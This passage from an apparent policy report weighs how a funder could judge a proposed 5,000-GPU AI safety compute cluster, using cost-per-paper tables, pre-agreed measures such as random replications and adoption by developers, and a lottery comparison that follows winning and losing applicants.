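All these problems apply to a safety cluster, and AI safety adds some of its own. A paper that acknowledges the cluster may describe experiments that could have run on a university server or on eight GPUs rented for a week. A paper may also fail to reduce any risk, because it describes a weakness that developers already know about or a safeguard that nobody will use. Research agents also make papers much easier to produce, so the count could triple with no increase in useful knowledge.

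The cost per paper for the 5,000-GPU machine depends heavily on assumptions. If each of its 350 users publishes one paper a year that used the machine, they will publish 1,750 papers over five years, and the $675 million budget works out to about $386,000 per paper. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Papers in five years | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| One paper per user per year | 1,750 | $386,000 |
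| The same, but including users' salaries at $240,000 a year | 1,750 | $626,000 |
| Research agents help each user write three papers a year | 5,250 | $129,000 |
| One paper per 31,000 GPU-hours, as on the CAIS cluster | 5,600 | $120,000 |
| Counting only extra papers, if the machine raises output by 50% | 583 | $1.16 million |
| Counting only extra papers, if the machine raises output by 29% | 393 | $1.72 million |

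The last two rows use the earlier estimates of how much the cluster would increase its users' output, 50% and 29%. These rows are the closest to what a funder wants to know, because they leave out papers that the users would have written anyway. But both percentages come from a formula with a guessed exponent. The highest cost per paper in the table is 14 times the lowest, for the same machine and users.

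The CAIS row is also the least reliable guide to how many papers a bigger cluster would produce. CAIS's chips were older, so each GPU-hour did less computation. Applying its rate of papers per GPU-hour to a much larger number of hours assumes that the field has enough ideas and people to write 1,100 papers a year on one cluster.

### Measures to agree before the purchase

A funder should choose the measures before buying the machine, publish them, and say when it will check them. Otherwise the facility's managers will be tempted to report whichever figure looks best in the year they need more money. The measures can include paper counts as a sign of activity, but those counts shouldn't decide whether the funder buys a successor.

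**Results that needed the machine.** Surveys of people who receive free computing are weak evidence that their work needed it. The facility could instead ask applicants, before deciding, what they will do if they are rejected, and then check what the rejected applicants did. If 40% of them finish the same project within a year on other computers, the machine was essential for at most about 60% of comparable projects. A funder could reasonably want the machine to be essential for at least half.

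**Adoption by AI developers.** The facility could count a method or test as adopted only if a company names it in public documentation or confirms in writing that it uses it. The facility should also ask what changed as a result, such as a delayed release, an extra test or a different training method. Companies will adopt some findings mainly because they improve products, and those shouldn't count. Ten qualifying cases over five years would cost $67.5 million each, so the funder has to decide in advance what one is worth. Counting adoptions would also miss useful warnings that companies would prefer to ignore.

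**Replications.** Each year the permanent testing team could pick 20 papers at random from those that used the cluster and repeat their main experiments. Random selection is important because authors would volunteer their strongest papers. At the CAIS rate of 31,000 GPU-hours per paper, the repeat experiments would use about 620,000 GPU-hours, under 2% of the yearly supply. If 14 of the 20 results hold up, the share for all papers that used the cluster could still be between about 46% and 88%, so the funder should wait for several years of results before drawing conclusions.

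These measures can show that the research was sound and that somebody used it. To find out how much of the research the machine made possible, the funder needs to know what similar teams achieved without the machine.

### Following the near misses

Near-miss applicants, who came close to winning time but didn't, are a better comparison group than researchers in general because they had an idea that needed computing, wrote an application and got through most of the review. The lottery in the proposed review system makes the comparison stronger because, on average, chance gives winners and losers equally good ideas, equally strong teams and equal access to other computers. Each month, 10 of 30 medium-sized applications win the draw, which makes 120 winners and 240 losers a year.

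The comparison would work like this:

1. **Fix the outcome in advance.** The facility writes down what counts as success, for example a finding, positive or negative, that answers the question in the application and that outside assessors consider useful for safety. Every applicant agrees to a follow-up of three years, whether or not they win.
2. **Record the draw.** Staff save the full list of 30, the 10 winners, and each team's earlier record. If the winners turn out to be much more experienced than the losers, the analysts can adjust for it.
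3. **Limit second chances.** A project that enters every monthly draw has only a 9% chance of still being without an award after six months, since (2/3)^6 = 0.09. The comparison group would soon disappear. The facility could make a losing project wait a year before entering again, while letting the team use small awards or propose something else.
4. **Follow both groups in the same way.** Staff contact every team after one, two and three years, and search for papers and code from all of them. Losers have little reason to reply, so the facility should pay them for their time.
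5. **Hide who won.** Assessors judge the results without seeing the acknowledgements, or they may give higher marks to projects that had an award.
6. **Compare the groups as the draw left them.** A winner who never used the time still counts as a winner. Leaving such teams out would remove the least organised teams from one group and not the other.

Suppose 45% of winners and 30% of losers succeed. If the winners had 44,000 GPU-hours each and the losers later got an average of 14,000 from the cluster, the 15-percentage-point difference came from 30,000 extra GPU-hours, or 5 points for every 10,000. Some losers will also have rented GPUs with their own money. Their results still belong in the comparison, because the funder wants to know how much better the researchers did than they would have done without the cluster.

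The drawback of making projects wait is that some of the 240 losing projects would have won a later draw, and a year's delay in AI research can make a question obsolete. But the facility already has to turn away many good applications, so the rule mostly changes which teams wait and for how long.

The main limit is the number of applications. With 120 winners and 240 losers, the standard error of the difference is about 5 percentage points, so one year of draws would probably reveal a gap of 15 points but miss a gap of 5. An effect as small as the 1.5 points in the study of 88 facilities would take about a hundred years of draws to detect. That is acceptable here because the funder shouldn't replace $675 million of equipment that makes so little difference. The estimates will be less precise than this because some teams will enter several draws.

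Winners may also publish code or models that help the losing teams, which would make the machine look less useful than it was. It would look more useful than it was if a winner answered a question before a losing team could. Staff can check for both effects by asking losing teams whether they used another project's results or abandoned their own project because of them.

The lottery covers only the middle of the ranking. The top 10 applications each month win automatically, so there is no similar group of rejected applications to compare them with. A facility without a lottery could compare the last few applications it accepted with the first few it rejected. This assumes that reviewers can barely tell them apart, which the wide disagreement among ALMA's reviewers supports. Awards over 1 million GPU-hours have about seven winners a year, too few for a statistical comparison, so staff should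 instead write a short history of each accepted project and each rejected one.

Comparing winners with losers shows whether machine time is better than nothing, but a funder also needs to know whether it is better than money. Each year, the facility could give 20 randomly chosen losers the cash value of an average medium award, about $169,000 each, and follow them as a third group. That would cost $3.4 million a year, or 2.5% of the machine's average yearly cost. One year's group of 20 would be too small to detect anything but a large difference, so the funder should plan from the start to run the comparison for all five years.

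If the draws begin when the machine opens, the teams from the first two years will have had at least two years to produce results by the end of the fourth year. Those 240 winners and 480 losers are enough to detect a difference of about ten points before the funder has to decide whether to buy a replacement.
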